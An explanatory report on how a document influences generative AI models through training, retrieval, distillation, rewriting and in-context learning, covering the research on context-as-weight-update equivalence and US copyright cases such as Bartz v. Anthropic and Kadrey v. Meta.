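# Training and use of AI models: where rules draw the line

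## What happens to a document in training and in use

Generative AI models handle documents at two stages. During training, a developer runs software that adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it predicts text, images or other data more accurately. During use, somebody runs the finished model to get an answer, and the model may work from documents supplied with the question. Copyright law, privacy law, commercial contracts and AI safety rules often treat the two stages differently. The distinction is mostly clear for one model and one document, but it is harder to draw when one model's output becomes training material for another, or when a provider saves what its users typed and trains on it later.

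### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a mathematical function. Its input is text that software has split into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number). Its output is a probability for every token that might come next. The function's calculations depend on its weights (also called parameters), which are numbers learned in training. A modern model has billions of them. The weights start out random, and at that point the model cannot turn an input into anything meaningful, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

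Training repeats one short cycle. In the forward pass, tokens go in and the model computes its probabilities for the next one. The software compares these with the token that actually follows in the document. In the backward pass it works back through the model and computes, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

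new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

The Copyright Office illustrates this with a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people". The update makes "people" a little more probable after "There are few", and does the same for each later token given the text before it. Nobody has to label anything, because the document contains both the input and the right answer.

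The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a large language model of the usual design: C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations. A newspaper article of 1,000 tokens accounts for roughly 2 × 10¹³ of them, or one part in 3.3 billion.

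Developers begin with pre-training, training a model on a huge and varied collection of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then updates the model's weights further, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, one type of fine-tuning, the updates favour outputs that scored well. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of how copyright applies along the AI supply chain, treats fine-tuning as essentially more training and notes that a different company often does it. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama 3 models, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models.

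Inference means running the model to produce an output. It needs only forward passes, which by the usual accounting take about two of the six operations in the formula, and it doesn't change the weights. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a likely one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The text the model works from is its context, which includes the question, the provider's hidden instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents. OpenAI's first GPT model had room for 512 tokens, too few for the newspaper article, while one version of Meta's Llama 4 had room for ten million.

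People usually use AI models through a system, such as ChatGPT, that combines one or more models with other software, which can search the web or a database for them. A developer can therefore often get the same practical result in two ways. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers keep a product up to date both by fine-tuning the model again and by connecting it to external databases of recent facts. Of the two, only fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

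### One newspaper article, five routes

Suppose a regional newspaper reports that engineers have found cracks in a bridge and that the council has voted to close it. The article is 1,000 tokens long, or about 750 words.

In pre-training, a crawler downloads the article, and filtering software keeps or discards it. Cleaning software strips out "Read more" links and sometimes the author's name. The developer copies the remaining text to fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches with other documents. After the resulting weight update, the developer could delete the article. Its effect would remain in the model as a minute change spread over billions of weights and mixed with the changes from every other document.

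The changes training makes to a model mostly capture general patterns, such as how news stories open, but sometimes they capture the text itself. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that learned patterns range from highly abstract to highly specific, and that the most specific are the memorised training data. The Copyright Office cites a test using Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given "Colorless", Llama 3 assigned "green" a probability of 20%, then assigned each correct next word more than 90%. The Office also cites a study which found that an older model, GPT-J, had memorised at least 1% of a training set of more than 200 million documents. Duplicates make memorisation more likely, so a wire story on a hundred sites is presumably more likely to be memorised than one published on a single site.

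In retrieval, a system gives the model the article when someone asks a question, such as why the bridge is shut. The system may search a database that its operator filled in advance. The paper that coined the term "retrieval-augmented generation", for example, used a downloaded copy of Wikipedia split into 100-word chunks. The system may instead search the live web. Anthropic's Claude can do this by writing search queries, passing them to a search engine and receiving the full text of the top results. In both cases the article enters the context and the model uses it to produce an answer, but the weights don't change. Copies can remain after the answer. The operator's database keeps one, and the Copyright Office notes that many chat systems store the conversation along with what they retrieved.

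A user can also paste the article into a chatbot. For example, a press officer might ask for a report on a school closure in the same style. The model follows the article's tone and structure from the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The effect can mathematically resemble a small, temporary change to the weights, but the stored weights do not change.

A model's ability to use its context is partly separate from the knowledge stored in its weights. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes training a model on document questions that it could not answer from memory. The model's score on a test of long-document understanding rose from 62.6 to 69.8, while its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20.9 to 18.7.

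Text that a user pastes into a chat can still be used for training later. In help pages that the Copyright Office quoted in 2025, OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it trains further on their conversations unless they opt out. Large providers generally promise business customers that they won't train on their data by default.

A document can also influence a model less directly, through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher's pre-training included the bridge article, its answer to a question about the bridge may mention the cracks and the vote, and that answer goes into the student's training set even if the student's developer never held a copy of the article. Facts clearly can pass this way, but the measured amounts of exact wording are small. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*,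 Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web texts and used it to train a student with 1.4 billion. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training text and counted the text as memorised if the model continued it exactly for another 50. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the texts and the student 0.07%. A model of the student's size that they fine-tuned directly on the texts had memorised 0.17%.

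That student trained on the same texts and learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities, but a competitor with ordinary access may see only the teacher's written answers. When Borkar and colleagues trained a student on generated text alone, the overall rate was again 0.07%, but the student reproduced 50 texts that the teacher had memorised and the directly trained model had not, compared with 18 for the earlier student. However, they had prompted the teacher with the openings of its own training texts, which makes recitation more likely. Answers to ordinary questions about a bridge would probably pass on less memorised text. Some evidence points the other way. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students could reproduce a non-trivial part of what their teachers had memorised, and *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that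 a teacher's probabilities can convey memorised data that the researchers had kept out of the student's training.

The last route is rewriting. A developer has one model rephrase the article and trains another on the result, a form of synthetic data. Developers now do this routinely. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes having a model turn each web document into a Wikipedia article, which reduced the average length from 1,243 tokens to 708. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents a dataset of 486 billion tokens made by rephrasing web pages. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes rewriting mediocre web text as textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs for a German-language model. Models trained only on these rewrites did about as well as models trained on web text that was better to begin with.

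Rewriting aims to keep the content. According to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), rephrasing "preserves the semantics while polishing the surface form". The rewritten document should therefore still include the cracks and the council vote, but few of the reporter's sentences.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Does the effect last after the query? | Does it reach other users? | Can someone remove it? | Can an outsider inspect it? | Is the article itself copied? |
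|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes, in the weights | Yes, including users of models built on those weights | Only by retraining or by imperfect "unlearning" | Rarely; developers disclose little, though memorised text can surface in outputs | Yes, repeatedly; also within the weights if memorised |
| Retrieval | Not in the weights; database and chat history may keep the text | Yes, if their questions fetch it too | Yes, by deleting the stored copies | Partly, where the answer links to its sources | Yes, into the context and often a database |
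| Pasting in | Only as long as the provider keeps the conversation, unless it trains on it | No, unless the provider trains on it | Yes, by deleting the conversation, if no training has happened | The user sees the text; later training is hard to detect | Yes, into the context |
| Distillation | Yes, in the student's weights | Yes, all users of the student | Only by changing the student; deletion at the teacher's end does nothing to it | Hardly; the article need not appear in the student's training data | Not necessarily; memorised passages may recur in the teacher's answers |
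| Rewriting | Yes, in the weights of the model trained on the rewrite | Yes | Easily before training; afterwards as in pre-training | Hardly; a search for the article's wording may find nothing | Yes, to make the rewrite; the training set may hold only the new wording |

If the newspaper retracts the story, an operator can delete it from a retrieval database in moments. Removing it from a trained model is harder, and regulators allow for that. The European Commission does not require providers to retrain models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, or to make them unlearn material, where this is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where getting that information would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such cases. Once a developer has published a model's weights for download, nobody can recall them.

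Inspection is weak nearly everywhere, and weakest where a document might pass from use into training. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) tests a way to detect this from outside. An auditor plants a rare marker in documents and gives good ratings to answers that respond to it in an odd style, such as with a string of emoji. If the provider uses the documents in reinforcement learning, the model should become slightly more likely to produce emoji when the marker appears. Across 100 simulated training runs, half of which broke the rules, the test caught 67% of the breaches (uncertainty range 33% to 77%) and wrongly flagged 10% of the compliant runs. The planted material had to make up 1% of the training interactions. A newspaper could hardly enforce a contract with this test, so for now customers largely have to trust a provider that promises not to train on their documents.

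### Where rules use the line

At least six kinds of rule depend on whether an activity counts as training or use. Under copyright law, it matters where copies are made and what each is for, a question now before the courts in cases such as the litigation against OpenAI in New York. Publishers use machine-readable opt-out signals to allow some automated uses of their pages, such as search, and refuse others. Contracts restrict what a customer may do with a model's outputs and what a provider may do with a customer's documents. Some AI laws impose duties once a model's training compute, the number of operations used to train it, passes a threshold, so someone has to decide which operations count. Safety testers examine a model in a particular state, and their results may be in doubt after a weight update, or after a new database or tool is added without changing the weights. Data protection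 law gives people rights over information about them, which a company can honour far more easily when the information is in a database than when it is in a model's weights.

All six face the same choice of whether the rule should follow the technical operation, its effect or its purpose. A rule about operations depends on whether anyone updated weights. That is fairly precise, but it would cover a pre-training update that left no recognisable trace of the bridge article and leave out a chatbot that summarises the article for every reader in the region. A rule about effects would depend on what lasts, who receives it and whether the text can be recovered. These matter to the newspaper but are the hardest to observe. A rule about purpose would separate a search engine from a substitute for the newspaper even where both use the same technology. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets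 technical standards for the internet, met this problem when it drafted a vocabulary for opt-out signals that assumed a clean split between training and use. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* records that participants then proposed categories based on what the user finally sees, each of which would include any training needed to produce it.

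## How far context does the work of a weight update

Several groups of researchers have argued since 2022 that reading a document in context is closer to training on it than the usual split between training and use suggests. Their firmest result is a theorem about the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. It states that some change to the weights would have the same effect on the model's next output as any given context. The theorem is sound, but the change it describes reproduces the context's effect on only one token of one answer, while most rules about training concern lasting changes.

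### A context rewritten as a matrix

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with two main parts. The attention layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, mixing in information from earlier tokens. A small feedforward network then processes each vector separately. A document in the context can therefore affect the feedforward network only by changing the vectors the attention layer produces.

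Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, build their proof on this fact. Write a for the vector that attention produces for some token when the context is missing, and c for the vector it produces when the context is there. The difference, d = c − a, is everything the context contributes. The feedforward network begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, W, so it computes Wc with the context and Wa without it. The proof needs a changed matrix, W + ΔW, that turns a into Wc. This one works:

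ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. To check the formula, multiply by a. Because aᵀa equals ‖a‖², the division cancels:

(W + ΔW) a = W a + W d = W (a + d) = W c

The rest of the network now receives exactly the numbers it would have received with the context, so its output is the same. ΔW is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so each of its rows is a multiple of that row. Such a matrix is called rank-one, and adding one is about the simplest way to change a matrix.

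The theorem requires that a is not zero, since the formula divides by its length. Other changes to W would also give the right output, but Dherin and colleagues prove that theirs has the smallest sum of squared entries among all those that make the first multiplication give the right result. The change can replace all the text before the token or only a passage, such as the article about the cracked bridge without the question that follows it. The theorem doesn't depend on how attention works inside, and it still holds if a different kind of layer replaces attention.

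The simplest form of the result covers one block without skip connections, which carry a block's input past the feedforward network and add it back afterwards. For real models, which have skip connections, the update must change the weights and also add d to the constants at the end of the block. With both changes, the equivalence holds through a whole stack of blocks. In a ten-layer test model, the two computations differed by about 0.000001.

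The first version of the theorem covered only the last token and the first block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended it to every token position, to any block, and to the usual arrangement of skip connections and layer normalisation (a step that rescales vectors to keep them in a steady range). The weight change is still rank one and has the same form, W(g − f)fᵀ / ‖f‖², where f is the full input to the feedforward network without the context and g is the full input with it. Innocenti and Achour tested this on five-layer models that had learned to fit straight-line functions. Each token position needed its own change, and the match was excellent.

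*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence for models that people use. The researchers worked out the weight changes that would replace a prompt in Google's Gemma 3 and in Falcon, another open model. One prompt asked for a single-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They removed the prompt, changed the weights instead, and compared the next token with the one the original model chose when given the prompt. At high numerical precision, the tokens always agreed. At the lower precision common in practice, 87.5% agreed for Gemma, and all agreed with a more stable version of the formula.

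A model's weights stay the same when it reads a prompt. Dherin and colleagues call the weight changes implicit because the hardware runs only the ordinary computation, which gives the same result as a computation with changed weights would. Goldwaser and colleagues add that being able to rewrite a context as a weight change does not show that the model follows any such learning procedure.

### A worked example

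Take a matrix with two rows and two columns, W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]]. Suppose that for some query the attention layer produces a = (1, 0) without the context and c = (2, 1) with it. Then:

- Without the context, Wa = (1, 0).
- With the context, Wc = (1×2 + 2×1, 0×2 + 1×1) = (4, 1).
- The context's contribution is d = (1, 1), and Wd = (3, 1).
- Since ‖a‖² = 1, the change is the column (3, 1) times the row (1, 0), so ΔW = [[3, 0], [1, 0]].

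The changed matrix is [[4, 2], [1, 1]]. Multiplied by (1, 0) it gives (4, 1), exactly what the context gave.

Suppose we keep the changed matrix and send in a different query, for which attention produces (0, 1). The original and changed matrices both give (2, 1), because the second column of the change is all zeros. By the theorem, the change has no effect on any input at right angles to a. But the context might have mattered a great deal to the second query. If it would have moved (0, 1) to (1, 2), the right answer was W(1, 2) = (5, 2), which requires a different change, [[0, 3], [0, 1]].

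The first change also affects some other queries. For the input (1, 1), the original matrix gives (3, 1) and the changed one gives (6, 2), even if the context had no bearing on that query. So the implied update is specific to the query that produced it, and for other queries it may have no effect or the wrong one.

A long answer makes the problem worse, because every new token is a new query. Goldwaser and colleagues had to calculate a new set of weights for each token of the robot's forecast, so a 40-token answer would take 40 sets. Each set absorbed the prompt and all the words so far. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights that is used for every later question, including those nobody had thought of when the model was tuned.

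### Whether the implied change resembles training

The theorem proves that some weight change has the same effect as the context, but not that training on the same text would produce a similar one. Earlier researchers had come closer to that second claim by arguing that a model reading examples in its context runs gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used in training.

The best-known version is by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Imagine a context with N examples, each an input x₁, x₂ and so on with its answer y₁, y₂ and so on, and a simple model that predicts y by multiplying x by a matrix. If the matrix starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, leads to this prediction for a new input x:

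prediction = (η / N) × sum over the examples of yᵢ × (xᵢ · x)

The dot product xᵢ · x measures how well an old input matches the new one, so the prediction is a sum of the old answers, each weighted by its input's match. A simplified attention layer computes the same kind of sum. It compares the current token with each earlier token and adds up the earlier tokens' contents in proportion to the match. Von Oswald and colleagues could therefore write down attention weights that perform one step of gradient descent exactly. When they trained one-layer models on such problems, with ten-number inputs, the models learned nearly the same solution. Adding layers corresponded to taking more steps, with some improvements on plain gradient descent.

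Von Oswald and colleagues used an attention layer without softmax, a normalising step that ordinary models have, and trained their models only on regression. They expected the finding to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that this setup is too different from real language models, which pick up in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text rather than by training on one narrow family of exercises. The hand-built construction would also require some of the matrices in a model like LLaMA to be more than 99.99% zeros, and real ones have far fewer.

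Shen and colleagues also argued from the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, but a language model reads from left to right and can answer differently when the examples are reordered. They confirmed the difference on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA with eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. The argument is weaker against training on one example at a time, where order does matter. They concluded only that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

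A related claim was that full-size language models in effect fine-tune themselves on their prompts. The evidence was a score for how closely the effects of in-context examples and real fine-tuning on the attention layers' outputs align, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) added a control missing from the original work, an untrained model. On one sentiment dataset the trained model scored 0.05 and the untrained one 0.09. An untrained model can't learn in context, so a score it can match is poor evidence of learning. On a second measure, which compared attention patterns, the trained model beat the untrained one on three of five datasets, so the resemblance may be partly real. The two processes also differ in structure, because when a model reads a prompt, each layer depends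 only on the layers before it, while in fine-tuning the change to a layer also depends on error signals from the layers after it.

These objections don't apply to the 2025 theorem because its claim is weaker. It assumes no particular task, special weights or simplified attention. The theorem is so general that its equation also holds for a model with random weights and for a meaningless prompt, where no learning takes place. Dherin and colleagues show that, as a prompt grows token by token, the sequence of implied weight changes can be written as gradient descent, but they concede that this is true of any series of additions to a matrix. Evidence that the implied changes do something like learning therefore has to come from experiments.

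The researchers took a single-layer transformer that had already learned to fit linear functions of two numbers from examples in its context. They gave it examples of a new function one at a time and calculated the implied change to W after each. They also fine-tuned W on the same examples, one by one, with a step size tuned to make the comparison fair. They then compared the two methods by the error on a test question and by the angle between the implied change and the fine-tuning gradient. The error fell in a very similar way in both, and the directions stayed closely aligned. But the model was tiny, and even its ten-layer version used vectors of 32 numbers, where a large language model uses thousands. Gradient descent in context was also already plausible for fitting linear functions. It is unknown whether the alignment would hold in a large model reading a newspaper article.

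### What models can do with the same material

A more practical comparison is to give one model the same text once in its context and once through fine-tuning, and then ask it questions. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using invented facts so that the model could not have learned the answers in earlier training.

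One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". The test gave descriptions of celebrities whose names had always come before their descriptions in the dataset, and asked for the names. With the whole dataset in its context, the model was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right. It did worse than guessing because it preferred names that had followed a description in the training set. So a model fine-tuned on the bridge story, with the engineer's name at the start of every sentence, might be able to say what she did but not who found the cracks.

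Context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in the other tests. It still gave better results on nonsense comparisons (if femp are more dangerous than glon, then glon are less dangerous than femp) and clearly better results on syllogisms. The largest dataset had 2,200 short articles about 110 made-up categories of animals and objects, with properties that passed from each category to its members. Context was better overall there too, although the researchers gave the model only an eighth of the articles at once because longer contexts confused it. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals in this dataset, perhaps because the answers could also be inferred from other facts. Both methods performed poorly when the only fact in the articles about a category was what it belonged to.

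Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the training documents in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. With this added data, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the model with the documents in context, and in many cases better. This suggests that much of the earlier gap arose because the training documents left these inferences unstated, and that a model can learn them through fine-tuning once they are written out.

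Other experiments had different results. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, artificial languages made of symbol strings with strict grammars. They supplied up to 1,024 example strings and tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to slightly corrupted ones. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning for most models on new strings from the same language, but the two did equally well on related languages. In-context results also varied widely between models and changed with the symbols the language used, while fine-tuning results were steady.

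Some of the disagreement in this literature comes from unequal comparisons. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, found that fine-tuned models had a reputation for handling unfamiliar material badly because studies had compared models of different sizes. When the models were the same size, fine-tuned ones could handle it well. Ghosh and colleagues also report that some studies that favoured fine-tuning gave it more examples, and some that favoured context had fine-tuned for only one to five passes over the data. Their own comparison equalises the data but not the computation, which fine-tuning needs during training and in-context learning needs at every query.

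A model can also take in a pattern from its context and fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found open models that encoded new meanings from the prompt in their internal vectors but struggled to apply them. Even the strongest commercial reasoning models tested were unreliable on a task that required applying such meanings.

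Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, propose a common currency. They count the bits that a context or a fine-tuning run saves a model when it has to encode the right answer, so a model that was nearly sure of the answer beforehand saves little. On average the saving splits into three parts:

saving = information stored about the question + repair of the model's starting assumptions − information lost in use

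The same equation holds for context and weights. Its middle part covers help that has nothing to do with content, such as learning that answers should be a single word, and it explains why examples with random labels can still improve a model's score. The last part covers failures like the one Lepori and colleagues describe. In Chlon and Huang's tests, neither learning in context nor training always did better. On two sets of tabular data, a model that reads 128 rows in its context beat decision trees trained on the same rows. In predicting air pressure on wings, a trained model beat one that learns in context when both had 128 designs, but with 32 designs the in-context model won in two runs out of three. These pairs were different kinds of model, so the results are better evidence about which tool to choose than about what one model does with a document.

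Context often works better than fine-tuning for drawing conclusions from a handful of documents, while fine-tuning often works better for learning the patterns in a large body of similar examples. The experiments therefore don't support treating context as either a weaker or a stronger form of training. A rule based on the assumption that a document has more influence in the weights than in context will sometimes have this backwards, at least for the user whose context contains the document.

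### Techniques between context and weights

Developers have good reason to want something between putting a document in context and training on it. Processing a long document again for every question is slow and expensive, and fine-tuning a whole model for every document is worse. Several techniques now combine parts of both approaches, which makes them hard to classify under any rule that allows only two categories.

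Context distillation trains a model to reproduce the effect of having a document in its context. The software runs the model on a question with the document in context (the teacher) and on the same question without it (the student). It then adjusts the student until the student's next-token probabilities match the teacher's. If it adjusts the student's weights, the document's effect is stored in them, and the new model behaves as though it were always reading the document. The software can instead adjust something other than the weights.

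One alternative is to train the key-value cache. As a model processes text, each attention layer computes two vectors for every token, a key used to match it with later tokens and a value that carries information to them. Software stores these vectors to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with the length of the document. *Cartridges* (2025) introduced a way to train a much smaller cache that stands in for the full one. In the procedure that *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) describes, the developer splits the document into chunks, has the model generate question-and-answer conversations about them, and starts with a short cache of fixed size. Context distillation on these conversations then adjusts the numbers in the cache without changing the model's weights.

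The result is a file that an operator can load in front of any question. According to *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), it is 10 to 100 times smaller than the cache it replaces. In the original experiments, researchers made one for a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few written sources, and used it with an 8-billion-weight Llama model to translate into English. An operator can also join these files for different documents without training them together. Making such a file is training by most everyday tests, since it involves a dataset, an error measure and gradient descent, but it is not a weight update because the model's weights don't change.

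A long document in the ordinary context already interferes somewhat with a model's answers to unrelated questions, and *Cartridges++* (2026) found that trained caches made this interference worse. A customer who loads a cache about bridges may get poorer answers about other subjects.

An adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product the software adds to one of the model's large weight matrices. Developers usually train adapters by fine-tuning, but a second network can also learn to read a document and generate an adapter in a single pass, without training on that document. The adapter is a separate file that an operator can attach for one customer and detach for the next, or merge permanently into the weights. *Cartridges* reports that, in its tests, caches did better than LoRA adapters, a common type, both on questions about the document and on other tasks.

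The rank-one theorem suggests another way to make a fixed change from a text. In the worked example, adding the two changes gives [[3, 3], [1, 1]], which produces the right result for both queries. It fails for a third query, (1, 1). If the context would have moved that input to (2, 1), the right result is (4, 1), but the combined matrix gives (9, 3). A matrix with two columns can give exact results for two independent queries but in general not for three, so a change meant for all queries has to be a compromise.

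Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, compute such a compromise. They run a model on sample inputs with and without an instruction, measure the differences in each layer, and solve for the single change that fits them best. They tested the method on the smallest of the Gemma 3 models that Goldwaser and colleagues used, with 1 billion weights:

| Task | Accuracy with the text in context | Accuracy with the fixed weight change |
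|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English words | 97% | 93% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79% | 48% |
| Looking up 8 invented facts | 100% | 99% |
| Looking up 32 invented facts | 100% | 91% |

The weight change captured simple instructions well and factual material less well. For the invented facts, accuracy also dropped sharply when a question was worded differently from the samples. A fixed weight change can therefore match the context on the questions it was fitted to but fall short of it when those questions are reworded.

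Test-time training is the closest of these methods to ordinary training, but its effects are the shortest-lived. When a question arrives, the software takes a few steps of gradient descent on the text in the context, or on examples in it. It answers with the changed weights and then usually restores the old ones. The weight updates may be gone in seconds, long before the provider deletes the saved chat.

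| Technique | What holds the document's effect | Where it sits | How long it lasts | Do the model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary context | Keys and values computed from the text | Working memory, sometimes a saved cache | The session, or as long as the operator keeps it | No |
| Context distillation into weights | Changed weights | The model itself | Until further training or replacement | Yes |
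| Trained cache | Learned keys and values | A separate file, loaded with the question | Until someone deletes the file | No |
| Generated adapter | Small matrices added to the weights | A separate file, unless merged | Until someone deletes it; indefinitely once merged | Only in effect while attached; permanently if merged |
| Fixed change computed from a prompt | A weight change and sometimes added constants | The model, or a stored difference | Until someone reverses it | Yes |
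| Test-time training | Temporary weight changes | Working memory | Usually one question or session | Yes, briefly |

### Persistence, reach and removal

Two methods can give the same output for one query and still differ in how long the effect lasts, whom it affects and whether anyone can undo it. The theorem covers only the output. The update it implies exists only as a calculation for one token, so it doesn't affect what the model does for the next user, and the effect ends when the context is removed.

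In real products, how long a document influences a model depends largely on what the operator keeps. A provider can store a conversation for years and put it back into the context whenever the user returns, so its effect can outlast many versions of the model. Test-time training changes the weights, but the change may be discarded after one answer. Whether the weights changed is therefore only a rough guide to how long a document's influence will last.

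Whether a change updates the weights doesn't determine how many users it affects. A provider's hidden instructions go into the context of every conversation, so a paragraph there affects every user without a weight update. An adapter changes the working weights, but perhaps for only one customer. A trained cache affects the users whose questions the operator loads it for. Changes to a shared model's own weights affect everyone by default, even people whose questions have nothing to do with the document.

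The clearest advantage context still has over a weight update is that information can be removed from it, although this takes some care. Chlon and Huang point out that the cache entries for later tokens contain information from earlier ones. If a user pastes in the bridge article, chats for a while and then asks the system to forget it, hiding only the article's own entries leaves traces of it in the later ones. The software has to recompute every entry after the deleted passage from the text that remains. The cache then holds no trace of the article, provided that the remaining text doesn't repeat it. The model's earlier answers may well repeat it, in which case they would have to be deleted too.

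Removing an article's effect from a model's weights is harder than deleting the article from a prompt. In principle a developer could record the update made for one article and subtract it later, but the result would not match a model trained without the article, because every later update was computed from weights the article had already changed. A trained cache or a detached adapter falls in between. If the file covers only one document, deleting it removes that document's effect on later answers. Removing one article from a file that covers a whole archive means training the file again, which takes far less computation than retraining the model but much more work than deleting a paragraph from a prompt.

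## Copyright and copying into a model's weights

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to reproduce a work. Developers copy works several times before training changes any weights, so most American lawsuits over training concern those copies and whether the law excuses them. Courts in Munich and London have also had to decide whether a finished model is itself a copy of its training material.

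### The copies a developer makes

According to the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), the plaintiffs and OpenAI agree that OpenAI made numerous copies while assembling and processing its datasets, and more during training. In its brief against a group of book authors, OpenAI (2026) accepts, for the purposes of its motion, that it used at least one of their books.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids intentionally removing details such as an author's name when the remover has reason to know that this will assist infringement. In a separate claim about how text is cleaned for training, news publishers argue that OpenAI designed its software to strip such details, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). OpenAI replies that its scripts look for usable prose on a web page and discard everything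 else.

A trained model is a harder case than a dataset. Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object that holds a work in stable form and from which somebody can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. Whether a model's weights meet that definition depends on whether anyone can get the work back out of them. They can meet it even though they are numbers, since an e-book is also a file of numbers. The question is most pressing when a model leaves the developer's servers, because its weights go with it. A developer can keep a dataset on its own servers or delete it, as OpenAI did in 2022 with two collections of books from the pirate site Library Genesis.

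### Fair use, one use at a time

The US Copyright Act has no specific exception for AI training, so developers rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission. The Act tells judges to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the work, since novels get more protection than factual reports;
3. how much of the work the copier took;
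4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The first and fourth factors usually decide a case. Under the first, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character and doesn't merely replace the original. A copy with a very different purpose is also less likely to take customers from the original, so the two factors often favor the same side.

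Judges apply the factors to a particular use, so the same copy can be lawful for one purpose and unlawful for another. Lawyers in the AI cases call this use-by-use analysis. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes to watch at home, but it warned that selling the recordings might be different. The standard example of this analysis is *Google Books*, a 2015 decision of the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in New York.

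Google scanned millions of books without permission. It let the public search them, showed short snippets around the search term, and let partner libraries download copies of the books they had supplied. The court separately approved the search, the snippets and the library downloads. The plaintiffs had pieced together up to 16% of a book from snippets. The court accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets, but this would count against Google only if the snippets were a significant substitute for the author's own expression. A reader who finds a historical date in a snippet and doesn't buy the book has taken a fact, which copyright doesn't protect.

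The court, however, judged the scanning by what Google meant to do with the scans, instead of asking, as the plaintiffs had urged, whether scanning alone was transformative. Both sides in the AI cases find support in *Google Books* because the court analyzed some steps separately and others together.

### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in San Francisco applied these rules to language models within days of each other in June 2025.

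In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training models on books was fair use, and so was scanning the printed books Anthropic had bought. Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, and Alsup held that building a permanent library from those copies was a separate use and not fair. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies. Alsup assumed, as the authors suing Anthropic contended, that the trained models held compressed copies of their books. He still ruled for Anthropic on training because the authors had not claimed that infringing text reached users.

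In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also called training highly transformative. Meta had downloaded books from Library Genesis, and he judged the downloading by its ultimate purpose, training the Llama models. With Meta's safeguards in place, the plaintiffs' experts could get Llama to reproduce no more than 50 words from any of their books. Meta won, but Chhabria thought that in many cases a developer would need to pay copyright holders.

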